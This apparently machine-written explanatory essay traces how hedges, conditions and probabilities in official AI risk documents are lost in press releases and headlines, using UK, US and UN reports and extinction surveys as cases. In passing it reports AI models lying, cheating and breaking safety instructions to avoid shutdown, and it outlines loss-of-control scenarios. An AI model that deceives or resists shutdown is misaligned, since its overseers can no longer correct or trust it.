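# How Worst-Case Wording in Official AI Risk Documents Changes on Its Way to Headlines

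## What worst-case wording says, and the steps from document to headline

Governments and expert panels publish assessments of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. For disasters they think improbable, they use worst-case wording, which describes the most harmful outcome they consider possible without saying that they expect it. Many people, including ministers, first learn of such an assessment from a news headline. By then, press officers, reporters and editors have shortened the original statement, and this shortening, or compression, can remove the words that showed how improbable the disaster was. It is unclear whether this leaves policymakers with more or less accurate beliefs about unlikely disasters, because a short warning may exaggerate a risk but may also be the only reason a minister hears of it.

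### The basic terms

A tail risk is a very harmful outcome that experts think improbable, or whose probability they know poorly. The name comes from statistics, where the tails of a distribution are the thin ends that contain extreme values. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the equivalent term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes." Its *Annex II Glossary* (2024) defines these as events whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be high. This definition covers both an outcome with a well-supported 0.1% chance and one whose chance nobody can estimate, though a careful author would describe them differently. For this reason James Painter of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, quoted in Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, thinks readers need to be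 told both the probability and how much confidence there is in the evidence behind it.

The UK government plans around a related idea, the reasonable worst case. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office adds that these scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. However, a reasonable worst case need not be very improbable. The guide puts a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill in the 5–25% likelihood band.

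A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim, such as "could" or "many experts doubt this". A condition is the "if" part of a warning, which states what must happen before the harm can follow. Probability words, such as "likely", "unlikely" and "a small chance", express chance without numbers. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 research review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that most people prefer to state uncertainty in words and receive it in numbers. Using words can also help speakers keep some credibility after a wrong prediction, but words are ambiguous. The UK government guide labels its 5–25% band "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* puts "highly unlikely" beside the same range for a cyber attack, so a reader who saw only the words would think the two risks were opposites.

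Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define a judge as calibrated if, over the long run and at every probability level, the proportion of statements that prove true equals the probability the judge gave them. Suppose two forecasters consider the same 200 possible accidents, and ten of them happen. Anna gave each accident a 5% chance, so she is calibrated, because ten is 5% of 200. Ben gave each a 30% chance, which implied sixty accidents, so he is not. A third forecaster who gave each a 0.5% chance, implying one accident, would also be badly calibrated, having understated the risk.

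Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that if someone gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it proves false, that alone does not invalidate the judgement. Their review found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were poorly calibrated, and they thought daily practice with probabilities was a plausible reason. Nobody gets that kind of practice with global disasters, so researchers have to test people's calibration on more common events or compare forecasts using other methods, such as scoring rules, which award points for accuracy.

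### What "cannot be ruled out" means

Risk assessments often state that a disaster "cannot be ruled out". This may mean only that its probability is above zero, which is true of almost everything. *Mythbuster* (2014), a blog post by Public Health England, then the country's public health agency, states that hundreds of people in the UK die each year in falls on stairs and that the agency would never describe even an everyday activity as carrying "no risk".

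The phrase can also mean that the evidence is too weak to set a low ceiling on the probability. The agency's example is a substance that harms one person in 100,000, which scientists test by looking at 10,000 people. About nine times in ten, such a study would find no cases. A reader's comment under the post gives a way to calculate the ceiling when a study finds no cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest risk that still fits the evidence at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 unharmed people, the ceiling is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true risk in the example. With 100 people, it is 3%. For a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet, there is no *n*, so experts have to argue for a ceiling from theory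 or from experience with other systems.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on food risks. Its *Inconclusive assessment* guidance formally classes a finding as inconclusive when assessors cannot quantify their uncertainty, or judge that the probability could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. Communicators should then avoid any language that suggests more is known. The guidance also covers when assessors may round a tiny probability down to zero. EFSA calls this "practical certainty" and leaves the threshold to decision-makers, since it depends on the benefits and drawbacks of their options. This seems to imply that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone will rule it out. Officials might dismiss a 1-in-10,000 chance of a power cut but not the same chance of a catastrophe.

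The phrase "cannot be ruled out" is consistent with a probability of 0.001% or of 40%, so a reader who wants an estimate has to look elsewhere in the document.

### From document to policymaker

Officials, or outside experts they commission, write the full text. They have space for definitions, conditions and dissent, and often assume a specialist reader. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), for instance, covers 95 risks and scenarios and is aimed at professionals who plan for emergencies, so officials issued a short guide alongside it for newcomers. An executive summary serves the same purpose within a single document. The authors usually write it themselves, in a few pages, and choose which qualifications to keep.

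The wording can next be shortened on the government's own website. *Write clear titles*, part of the guidance for the UK site GOV.UK, normally limits page titles to 65 characters because Google cuts off the rest. *Write clear summaries* limits the description beneath the title to 160 characters. The title "AI could cause catastrophic harm if several controls fail at once" has exactly 65 characters, including a hedge and a condition, which leaves no room for a probability or a date.

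Press officers write the press release for the day of the launch, often with quotations from a minister or the chair of the expert panel. In the UK, propriety guidance from the Government Communication Service (2020), the civil service's communications profession, requires them to present their department's policies to the public and always to reflect the ministerial line clearly. The service's *Modern Media Operations* (2017) also forbids them to oversell policies or mislead the public. A press officer who follows both will write accurately, but has good reason to give more space to what the government is doing about a risk and less to how improbable the risk is.

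A reporter then writes an article from the release, the document or both. News agencies send their reporters' articles, called wire stories, to many outlets at once. In GetReligion's *Headline most likely to be corrected pronto* (2011), a columnist for an American agency said its Washington desk put a headline on his column and sent it to hundreds of newspapers. The copy desk at each paper that ran the column wrote its own headline, so one carefully hedged text can appear under dozens of different headlines.

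Editors often write the headlines on reporters' stories, and reporters rarely see them in advance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The National Association of Science Writers' *Science Writers and Headlines* gives a practical reason: in print, a headline has to fit a given typeface and layout, and the writer does not know where on the page the story will run. At the American public broadcaster NPR, however, the reporter drafts a headline and settles the final version with an editor, according to *The anatomy of an NPR headline* (Castillo, 2025). Even there, a headline usually communicates a single idea, however much the article contains. Describing a tail risk takes at least two ideas, how large the harm would be and how unlikely it is.

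Headline writers face pressures besides length. Vincent (2025), in *Guardrails for News Headlining*, lists lack of time, the wish to match search terms, and the fear that nobody will open the story. He also notes that the editor who decides the headline has different incentives from the reporter, who has to deal with the sources again. Social media editors may shorten the text again for a post. An AI system may also condense the article for a reader who asks for a summary, and no editor checks that wording.

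Ministers receive this information by two routes, the press office and submissions from officials. The Government Communication Service expects media teams to monitor the news around the clock and make sure ministers hear of relevant stories quickly, ideally from their own staff first. A submission is a formal paper of evidence and recommendations, which reaches the minister in a package of documents known as the "box". The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* explains that special advisers, the minister's political appointees, help manage that flow. Space is limited in submissions too. A UK government template from the time of the 2010–2015 coalition allows two A4 pages for the discussion, so that the minister can read the submission in under five minutes. A minister may therefore read about a tail risk in a headline that omits the odds and, on the same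 day, in a submission that has room to include them.

### What compression can remove

The example and headlines below are invented to make the possible losses easier to compare. A ministry commissions a report from an independent panel of twelve experts, who write: "If all the safety controls on an advanced AI system failed at once, which we think has a 2% chance of happening by 2035, the chance of catastrophic harm would be about 10%. Four of our members think both figures far too high." The report also covers the benefits of AI in hospitals.

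| Loss | Headline |
|---|---|
| The probability | AI could cause catastrophe by 2035 if safety controls fail, panel finds |
| The condition | Panel puts risk of AI catastrophe by 2035 at 10% |
| The time frame | Panel sees 1-in-500 risk of AI catastrophe |
| The source's standing | Government warns of AI catastrophe |
| Disagreement among experts | Experts united on danger of AI catastrophe |
| The tail risk itself | AI will cut hospital waiting times, report finds |

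When a headline leaves out the probability, the reader has only "could", which would be just as true if the panel had said 60%. The effect of leaving out the condition is easier to measure. If catastrophe can happen only if the controls fail, its overall probability is the chance that they fail (0.02) multiplied by the chance of harm once they have failed (0.10), which is 0.002, or 1 in 500. The headline figure of 10% is therefore fifty times too high, although that number appears in the report.

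A probability without a time frame is hard to use, because the chance of any event grows with the period covered. The British register uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards and a two-year period for malicious acts such as cyber attacks. A newspaper that printed "5%" for both would make them look equal, although a 5% chance over five years is roughly 1% a year and a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year.

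The source's standing matters because a government warning, unlike a discussion paper, suggests that ministers have accepted a conclusion and may act on it. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) prepared *Frontier AI* (2023) for an international summit, and the paper's web page carries a notice that it "does not represent government policy". A headline can easily lose this distinction, because "government" is shorter than any accurate description of such a paper and makes for bigger news. It can just as easily leave out disagreement. A third of the invented panel thinks the figures are far too high, and a reader who knew this would probably settle on a number below 1 in 500.

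These five losses mostly make a disaster seem more probable or more official than the document's writers meant. Leaving out the tail risk makes it seem less probable. The hospital headline is accurate, but its reader will go on treating the chance of catastrophe as zero when the panel put it at 1 in 500. The IPCC glossary gives the reason for reporting such outcomes, which is that an outcome with very large consequences may be a material risk even if it is not the most likely one.

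## Four official AI risk documents compared with their coverage

Real documents often lose several qualifications at once, and journalists are not the only people who remove them. Four official texts on AI risk show this. The first two, from October 2023, are a paper on the future risks of AI by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science, and a speech on the subject by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The third, released in March 2024, is a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small American company. The fourth, published in July 2026, is the first assessment by a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up.

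### The GO-Science paper, October 2023

The UK Government Office for Science gave two versions of its warning in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), one in the body and one in the executive summary. "Frontier AI" is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the body, the office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable future systems, "if misaligned or inadequately controlled". A misaligned system can pursue an objective in ways its makers did not intend. A note defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. In the next paragraph, the office reported that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes" to such an outcome. Others worried that nobody could independently test claims about hypothetical systems, or that the debate drew attention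 away from more immediate harms.

The writers cut this to three sentences for the summary. They kept the phrase about insufficient evidence, added misuse to the list of things that could go wrong, and replaced "very low likelihood" with "highly unlikely". They also named three conditions. AI systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off.

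The body of the document allows for people giving an AI system control as well as the system taking it. It describes overreliance as one route to disaster, in which people keep handing critical systems to AI until they can no longer take them back. Someone who read only the summary might think a disaster required an AI to seize power, so on this point the summary made the risk look smaller.

All three conditions must hold together, so leaving one out can substantially raise a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives each condition a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones have been met. The chance of all three is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A reader who knew of only two would estimate 9%.

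GO-Science defined its probability words in a "probability yardstick" at the end of the paper. The yardstick, from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, matches seven expressions to percentage ranges. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20%, and "remote chance" means 0–5%. If the summary uses "highly unlikely" in this sense, many experts thought the chance of extinction or collapse was 10–20%. But the body of the paper says "very low likelihood", which is not on the yardstick and sounds closer to "remote chance".

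The writers used yardstick terms for their own forecasts, for example that it was "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable. They did not explain whether the scale also applied to opinions they were reporting. They also did not say how many experts they meant by "many". More than fifty people contributed to the paper, and "many" could mean twenty or forty-five. They gave no date for the existential threat, although the paper's scenarios run to 2030. A minister who read the whole paper could not have worked out what probability the experts had in mind.

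The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, omits the tail risk. Press officers wrote that opinions on the risks varied, and described the GO-Science paper in one sentence as covering uncertainties, possible risks and scenarios. The release lists loss of control among the risks covered in a companion paper and as a topic for the coming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but does not mention an existential threat. Most of it is about the speech, the summit and the government's plans, as expected from press officers, who have to reflect the ministerial line.

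The release also omits the notice at the top of the paper, "Not a statement of government policy". It quotes Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, calling the UK the first country to "formally summarise" the risks. The release doesn't mention the existential threat, so journalists who quoted the sentence about it must have got it from the paper or a briefing.

City A.M., a London business newspaper, used the headline "No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity". No10 is the prime minister's office. The headline leaves out the conditions and the experts who thought the threat highly unlikely. It also presents a discussion paper by scientific advisers as an admission by the prime minister, though nobody in the article says those words.

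The City A.M. article restored much of this context. It quoted the summary's main sentence with its "if" clause, reported the "highly unlikely" assessment in the fourth paragraph, and mentioned in the eighth that the paper's contents were not government policy. However, it attributed the assessment to experts in GO-Science itself, when the paper had attributed it to "many experts". Readers would have wrongly concluded that the government's own scientists had settled on a low estimate. The article also left out one of the three conditions, control over critical systems, and wrote of AI wiping out the human race, though GO-Science's definition includes societal collapse.

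The Irish news site The Journal kept much closer to the original in its headline, *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*. The headline accurately credits a "UK government paper", though it does not mention that the paper is not policy. Like City A.M.'s headline, it leaves out the probability, the conditions and the disagreement. GO-Science had put its estimate of likelihood in a separate sentence, so an editor could copy the main sentence almost word for word and still omit the estimate.

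The two articles differ more than their headlines do. The Journal gave the "very low likelihood" and all three conditions in its second paragraph. It also described the proposed routes to disaster, but it wrote that over-reliance "was judged to be a threat". GO-Science had reported only that people had proposed it as a pathway.

GO-Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030. It stated that they were not predictions, and that it had left out largely benign scenarios because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult futures. City A.M. called the scenarios "plausible", but then reported that researchers "warn of the possibility" of terrorists trying to develop bioweapons with AI. In the paper, this happens in an imagined 2030 in which developers have released highly capable open-source systems without much safety infrastructure. That background is hard to fit into a sentence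 of news. Without it, and without knowing that GO-Science had excluded the benign futures, a reader could easily mistake the scenarios for a forecast.

The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, an explainer on the same papers, quotes the experts' opinion as "unlikely", where GO-Science wrote "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means 25–35%, so dropping "highly" doubles the midpoint from 15% to 30%. Most newspaper readers have never seen the yardstick, but officials who use it at work might well apply it.

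### Sunak's speech, 26 October 2023

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over it, that there was a real debate, and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did. He gave no number or date, but he was more explicit about how unlikely the disaster was than the press release for the speech.

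The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) quotes this passage but replaces its first words, "And in the most unlikely but extreme cases", with an ellipsis. Sunak's sentence about criminals using AI therefore runs on into his sentence about losing control of it, and losing control follows cyberattacks and fraud as one more thing that might happen. Readers could see that the newspaper had cut something, but not that the missing words described losing control as unlikely.

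The article reports that Sunak did not want to be "alarmist", but it omits the experts who thought the disaster would never happen and Sunak's remark about losing sleep. The Independent also quoted GO-Science's sentence on the existential threat, but again omitted the opinion that the threat was highly unlikely.

The headline changed the meaning of a comparison. Sunak had quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority "alongside" other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The article's first sentence reports this correctly, but in the headline the extinction risk is "on same scale as" those dangers. Two risks can deserve equal priority and still differ in probability. If one has a 10% chance of killing a million people and another has a 0.01% chance of killing a billion, the expected number of deaths is 100,000 for both. The UK's 2026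 risk guide puts a severe pandemic in the 5–25% band. A reader who thought "same scale" referred to likelihood could therefore assume a similar probability for extinction, which Sunak never suggested.

Other outlets covered the same speech differently. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) kept the idea of priority, but its headline has "AI safety" where Sunak had spoken of extinction, so people who read only the headline would not have learned of the tail risk. The Hindu gave a fair idea of the probability by putting "unlikely but extreme" near the top of its report. However, it exaggerated who was behind the warning by describing the accompanying papers as the work of the UK's intelligence agencies, when the government had said only that they drew on sources including intelligence assessments.

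Specialists also interpreted the speech and papers very differently. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, gathered their comments for journalists in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI works on keeping AI systems to human intentions, cited the companion paper from the science and technology department and wrote that the government had made "the bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought that the speech and report showed attention moving away from existential risks towards "more real risks" such as misuse. Mike Cook of King's College London complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. A reporter could have used these comments to support a story that the government was predicting catastrophe or one that it was losing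 interest in that risk.

### Gladstone AI's report for the US State Department, March 2024

Gladstone's three writers spoke to more than 200 people in government and industry and delivered a 247-page report to the State Department under a $250,000 contract. Billy Perrigo broke the story in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. He reported that the first page carries a disclaimer that the recommendations "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. Most attention went to the warning that the most advanced AI could, in a worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

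"In a worst case" places an outcome at the worst end of what the writers think possible, without indicating how likely it is or under what conditions it would happen. Apart from "could", the phrase is the only sign in the sentence that they did not expect the outcome.

The web page for the TIME article contains four versions of this warning. The most careful is the opening sentence, in which the government must act to avert substantial national security risks, which could, in the worst case, cause an extinction-level threat. In the headline, the government must act to avert the extinction-level threat. TIME dropped "could" and "in the worst case" and turned a call for action on a group of risks into a call for action on the worst of them.

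The page's code also contains a short description of the kind that search engines can display below a title. The description also omits the source, so TIME itself asserts the need to avert the threat. A shorter title at the foot of the page is "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says". The word "risk" implies some uncertainty, so this is not a prediction, but the title would fit equally well on a report that put the chance of extinction at 50%.

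The headline of Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, kept more of the hedging. It retained "could" but dropped the worst-case qualifier. Egan included both in the article, but wrote that the report "flatly states" the warning, an odd description of a claim with two hedges. Like Perrigo, he put the hedges outside the quotation marks and the extinction-level threat inside them, so anyone who copied only the quoted words would lose the hedges.

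Both outlets were careful about the report's official status. TIME used "Government-Commissioned Report" in its headline and put the disclaimer in the fifth paragraph. CNN's headline has "State Dept.-commissioned report", and in the fourth paragraph Egan reported an official's statement that the report did not represent the government's views. Both labels accurately show who paid for the report, but not who wrote it.

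Gladstone was a four-person company that ran AI briefings for government employees, and parts of its report recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. One of the report's three writers had since left to start a political fundraising group that would campaign for AI safety laws, and the group launched the day the report came out. TIME included all of this in its article. These facts don't make the warning wrong, but they are relevant to how much a reader should trust it.

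The coverage gives a probability, but for a broader outcome than extinction. Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan reported answers from 4% to 20%, along with Gladstone's caution that these were informal and likely to be biased. An effect can be global and irreversible without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. A headline that put "20%" next to "extinction-level" would have combined two separate claims from the report.

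These estimates at least had a time frame. No widely recognised incident of this kind happened in 2024, but a single outcome cannot show whether the experts were well calibrated.

Egan reported disagreement about when artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-like or greater ability, could arrive. Several AI companies had said it could be by 2028, while others thought it much further away. Gladstone considered this kind of AI the main source of the danger that people would lose control. The outside expert in TIME's article, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt Gladstone's proposed ban on training the largest AI models. His assessment is useful to a policymaker but doesn't help readers judge how probable the catastrophe is.

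### The UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has forty members and a mandate to record both agreement and disagreement among scientists. In the executive summary of its preliminary report, the panel wrote that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The warning is loosely conditional, since the danger would presumably shrink if risk management caught up. The panel gives no probability or date, and the summary has no scale to define "may". According to a disclaimer, members broadly agree with the findings but do not have to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether any of them doubted this one.

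Shortening did not always make the panel's wording stronger. In the main text, the panel wrote that researchers increasingly observe deception by AI in practice, and gave examples of models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". The summary specifies that systems violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings", a qualification missing from the longer passage.

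The press release for the launch contained a more dramatic line from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or because of malicious users. The executive summary does not include this sentence. Its closest statement is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which can plan and act towards goals on their own, will not violate instructions. The panel added that some already do.

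Violating an instruction is a much smaller matter than causing a catastrophe, and an agent might do it many times without serious harm. Bengio's statement is still defensible because, like "cannot be ruled out", it is true whenever the probability is above zero. But he made it in his own name, and Xinhua attributed it to him. A headline crediting it to "the UN panel" would make it look like a finding that forty scientists had agreed on.

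Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) is hedged about as much as the panel's summary. Reuters kept "may" and used "unchecked" to refer to the gap in risk management. "May pose catastrophic risks" is perhaps weaker than "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", because a risk might never become an outcome.

The headline is faithful partly because the panel's sentence had few qualifications to lose. GO-Science gave an opinion on likelihood, three conditions and a hint of disagreement, which was more than a short headline could hold. Simply counting lost qualifications would therefore make the vaguer document's coverage seem better.

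A more ordinary claim was reported less accurately. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited "one study" which found that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters story with the subheading that "AI task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". This presents one study's finding as established fact and extends it from certain software tasks to tasks in general. The word "complexity" has some basis, since the panel used it in a note to a chart of similar measurements.

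The growth is fast at either rate. A doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, and a doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. But progress in software does not show how quickly AI is improving at nursing or teaching. The claim has nothing to do with disasters, so lack of space would be enough to explain the missing qualifications, without any wish to frighten readers.

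Some coverage left the catastrophe out of the headline, such as *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* on the technology site Engadget (Moon, 2026). The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to its web page, is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, and the panel opened its review of the evidence with the same subject. The tail risk takes up only a small part of the document, so an editor can fairly summarise the whole without mentioning it.

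The Jerusalem Post's page title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, is wrong about who would suffer the harm. Someone may have run together the words "science" and "catastrophic harm" from Bengio's statement. The page's separate title for Twitter, about AI outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, matches what he said. Readers could therefore see different warnings for the same article, depending on where they found the link.

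The report's official status is also easy to misread. According to its disclaimer, it "does not represent the views of the United Nations", and the panel's members serve in their personal capacities. "UN panel" is fair shorthand for a body that the General Assembly established, but the phrase "UN report" in Engadget's headline suggests more official backing. The launch may have encouraged this reading, since Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report with the panel's co-chairs at a UN briefing.

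### How one review could support opposite headlines

A document can also contain both a reassuring finding and a worrying one. For example, outside reviewers might check an AI company's report that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. They might conclude that the company is probably right, mainly because its models are not yet capable enough to do such damage, but that its evidence is too weak to rule out a higher risk.

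An editor could accurately write "Reviewers agree risk from company's AI is low" or "Reviewers find AI company's evidence on risk too weak". The two findings are compatible because a reviewer might think the chance of a catastrophe is probably about 1% and also that the available evidence is consistent with 10%. Someone who saw only the first headline would miss how uncertain the estimate was, while someone who saw only the second would probably think the reviewers considered the risk high.

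### Where each loss occurred

The table shows which elements of each original passage remained in the press release, headlines and articles. "Not given" means that the original passage did not contain that element. The table has no column for the time frame because none of the four warnings included a date. For Gladstone's report, "in a worst case" counts as probability wording, and the disagreement is about when artificial general intelligence might arrive. Only GO-Science is known to have supplied a scale for its probability words. Sunak gave none, the UN panel's summary has none, and neither TIME nor CNN reported one from Gladstone.

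| Document | Step | Tail risk | Probability wording | Condition | Source's standing | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science paper | UK Government press release | Lost | – | – | – | – |
| GO-Science paper | City A.M. headline | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| GO-Science paper | City A.M. article | Kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept | Altered |
| GO-Science paper | The Journal headline | Kept | Lost | Lost | Partly kept | Lost |
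| GO-Science paper | The Journal article | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept |
| Sunak's speech | The Independent headline | Kept | Lost | Not given | Kept | Lost |
| Sunak's speech | The Independent article | Kept | Lost | Not given | Kept | Lost |
| Sunak's speech | LBC headline | Lost | – | – | – | – |
| Gladstone report | TIME headline | Kept | Lost | Not given | Kept | Lost |
| Gladstone report | Egan (CNN) headline | Kept | Partly kept | Not given | Kept | Lost |
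| Gladstone report | Egan (CNN) article | Kept | Kept | Not given | Kept | Kept |
| UN panel report | Reuters headline | Kept | Not given | Kept | Partly kept | Not given |
| UN panel report | Moon (Engadget) headline | Lost | – | – | – | – |

These cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each loss is. All the articles are in English, and striking headlines are easier to find than dull ones. To measure frequency, researchers would have to select articles without first seeing the headlines.

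## Coverage of expert statements, interviews and surveys on AI extinction

Much of the news about AI and extinction has started from short sources, such as a one-sentence statement, an answer in a television interview, a survey result or a social media post. Editors have less to cut from these than from a long official report with many qualifications, and some include a percentage. Coverage of these sources therefore gives some idea of whether a warning keeps its meaning better when it starts out short or numerical.

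### The 22-word statement of May 2023

Sunak's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war came from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

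The whole statement has 22 words and 141 characters, so it would fit within GOV.UK's 160-character limit for page summaries. It contains no probability, date or condition that an editor could drop.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the drafters kept the statement short because a long menu of proposed measures would have diluted the message. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The GO-Science paper included the experts' disagreement and headline writers left it out, whereas the drafters of this statement had removed it before any journalist saw the text. A reader could easily mistake the long list of famous names for agreement about the odds.

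Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, objected that the statement names no pathway to extinction. Readers can break a pathway into steps and judge each one, as with GO-Science's three conditions. Without one, the risk is hard to estimate, and readers have to rely on the signatories' reputations. But a more specific statement would probably have had fewer signatures, and the short one showed that worry about extinction was common among the people building AI.

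The statement's publishers were among the first to change its meaning. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had compared priorities, not the size of the risks. The Independent made the same change in its headline on Sunak's speech five months later. The British news agency PA was more careful, reporting that experts wanted the risks of AI treated with the same urgency as pandemics or nuclear war.

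### Matt Clifford's television interview, June 2023

A week after the statement, the British channel TalkTV interviewed Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on a government AI taskforce, and asked him for the percentage chance that AI could wipe out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he replied. He then returned to the nearer dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he said could produce threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans". He based this on "where we would expect models to be in two years' time".

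Clifford used "expect" for what AI models would be able to do and "could" for the deaths. For anyone to die, someone would have to obtain a capable model, decide to attack people with it and succeed. Suppose there was an 80% chance that models would be capable enough within two years, and a 2% chance that someone would then use one to kill many people in that time. The chance of both would be 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6%. A headline that applies "two years" to the deaths makes the date of the capability look like the date of the attack.

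Several sites published the same PA report under different headlines. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* stays close to what Clifford meant, since "help produce" leaves room for a human attacker. McShane (2023) published the PA text on the website of the radio station LBC as *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*. That headline still refers to what AI might be powerful enough to do, but it makes AI the killer. The photo caption below it also leaves out the weapons and describes AI systems that "could 'kill many humans' within just two years' time".

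Both sites kept "could" in their headlines but left out "not all humans". That qualification appears in both articles only after several paragraphs about the extinction statement. A reader who stopped before then might reasonably have thought Clifford was predicting when humanity could die out.

The technology site Verdict reversed Clifford's meaning by dropping the word "not". It reported that he believed there was a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out humanity, when he had said the chance was "not zero". Although Clifford was answering a question about percentages, his reply meant only that extinction cannot be ruled out.

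The interview contained a second two-year figure, which made confusion more likely. Clifford conceded that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" as an estimate of when computers would surpass human intelligence. Verdict's opening sentence said society had perhaps two years to "save the world", which matches neither that estimate nor his remark about weapons.

The engineering body IET reported Clifford as saying that headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views. In a Twitter post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the risks were real and deserved urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". He had a good case about the timing, but "kill many humans" was his own phrase, and he had mentioned two years in the same sentence. He was speaking on television, so he could not revise the sentence as he could have in a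 written report.

### The AI Impacts survey, January 2024

For a survey, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

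The figure was accurate, but the surveyed researchers had answered a broader question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, reported answers to three versions of that question, each from a different part of the sample. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period.

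| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no period given | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no period given | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The headlines dropped the phrase about disempowerment. A permanently disempowered humanity might be alive and even comfortable, but unable to decide its own future. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment would have answered 5%, and the headline would have overstated that person's estimate of extinction fivefold. The answers don't show how respondents divided their 5% between the two outcomes.

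"Researchers think there's a 5% chance" also suggests more agreement than the survey found. A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave 5% or less and at least half gave 5% or more. The means, 16% and 19%, are much higher because some people gave very high answers. For example, if nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. A more frightening headline could have used either of the survey's means without misquoting it.

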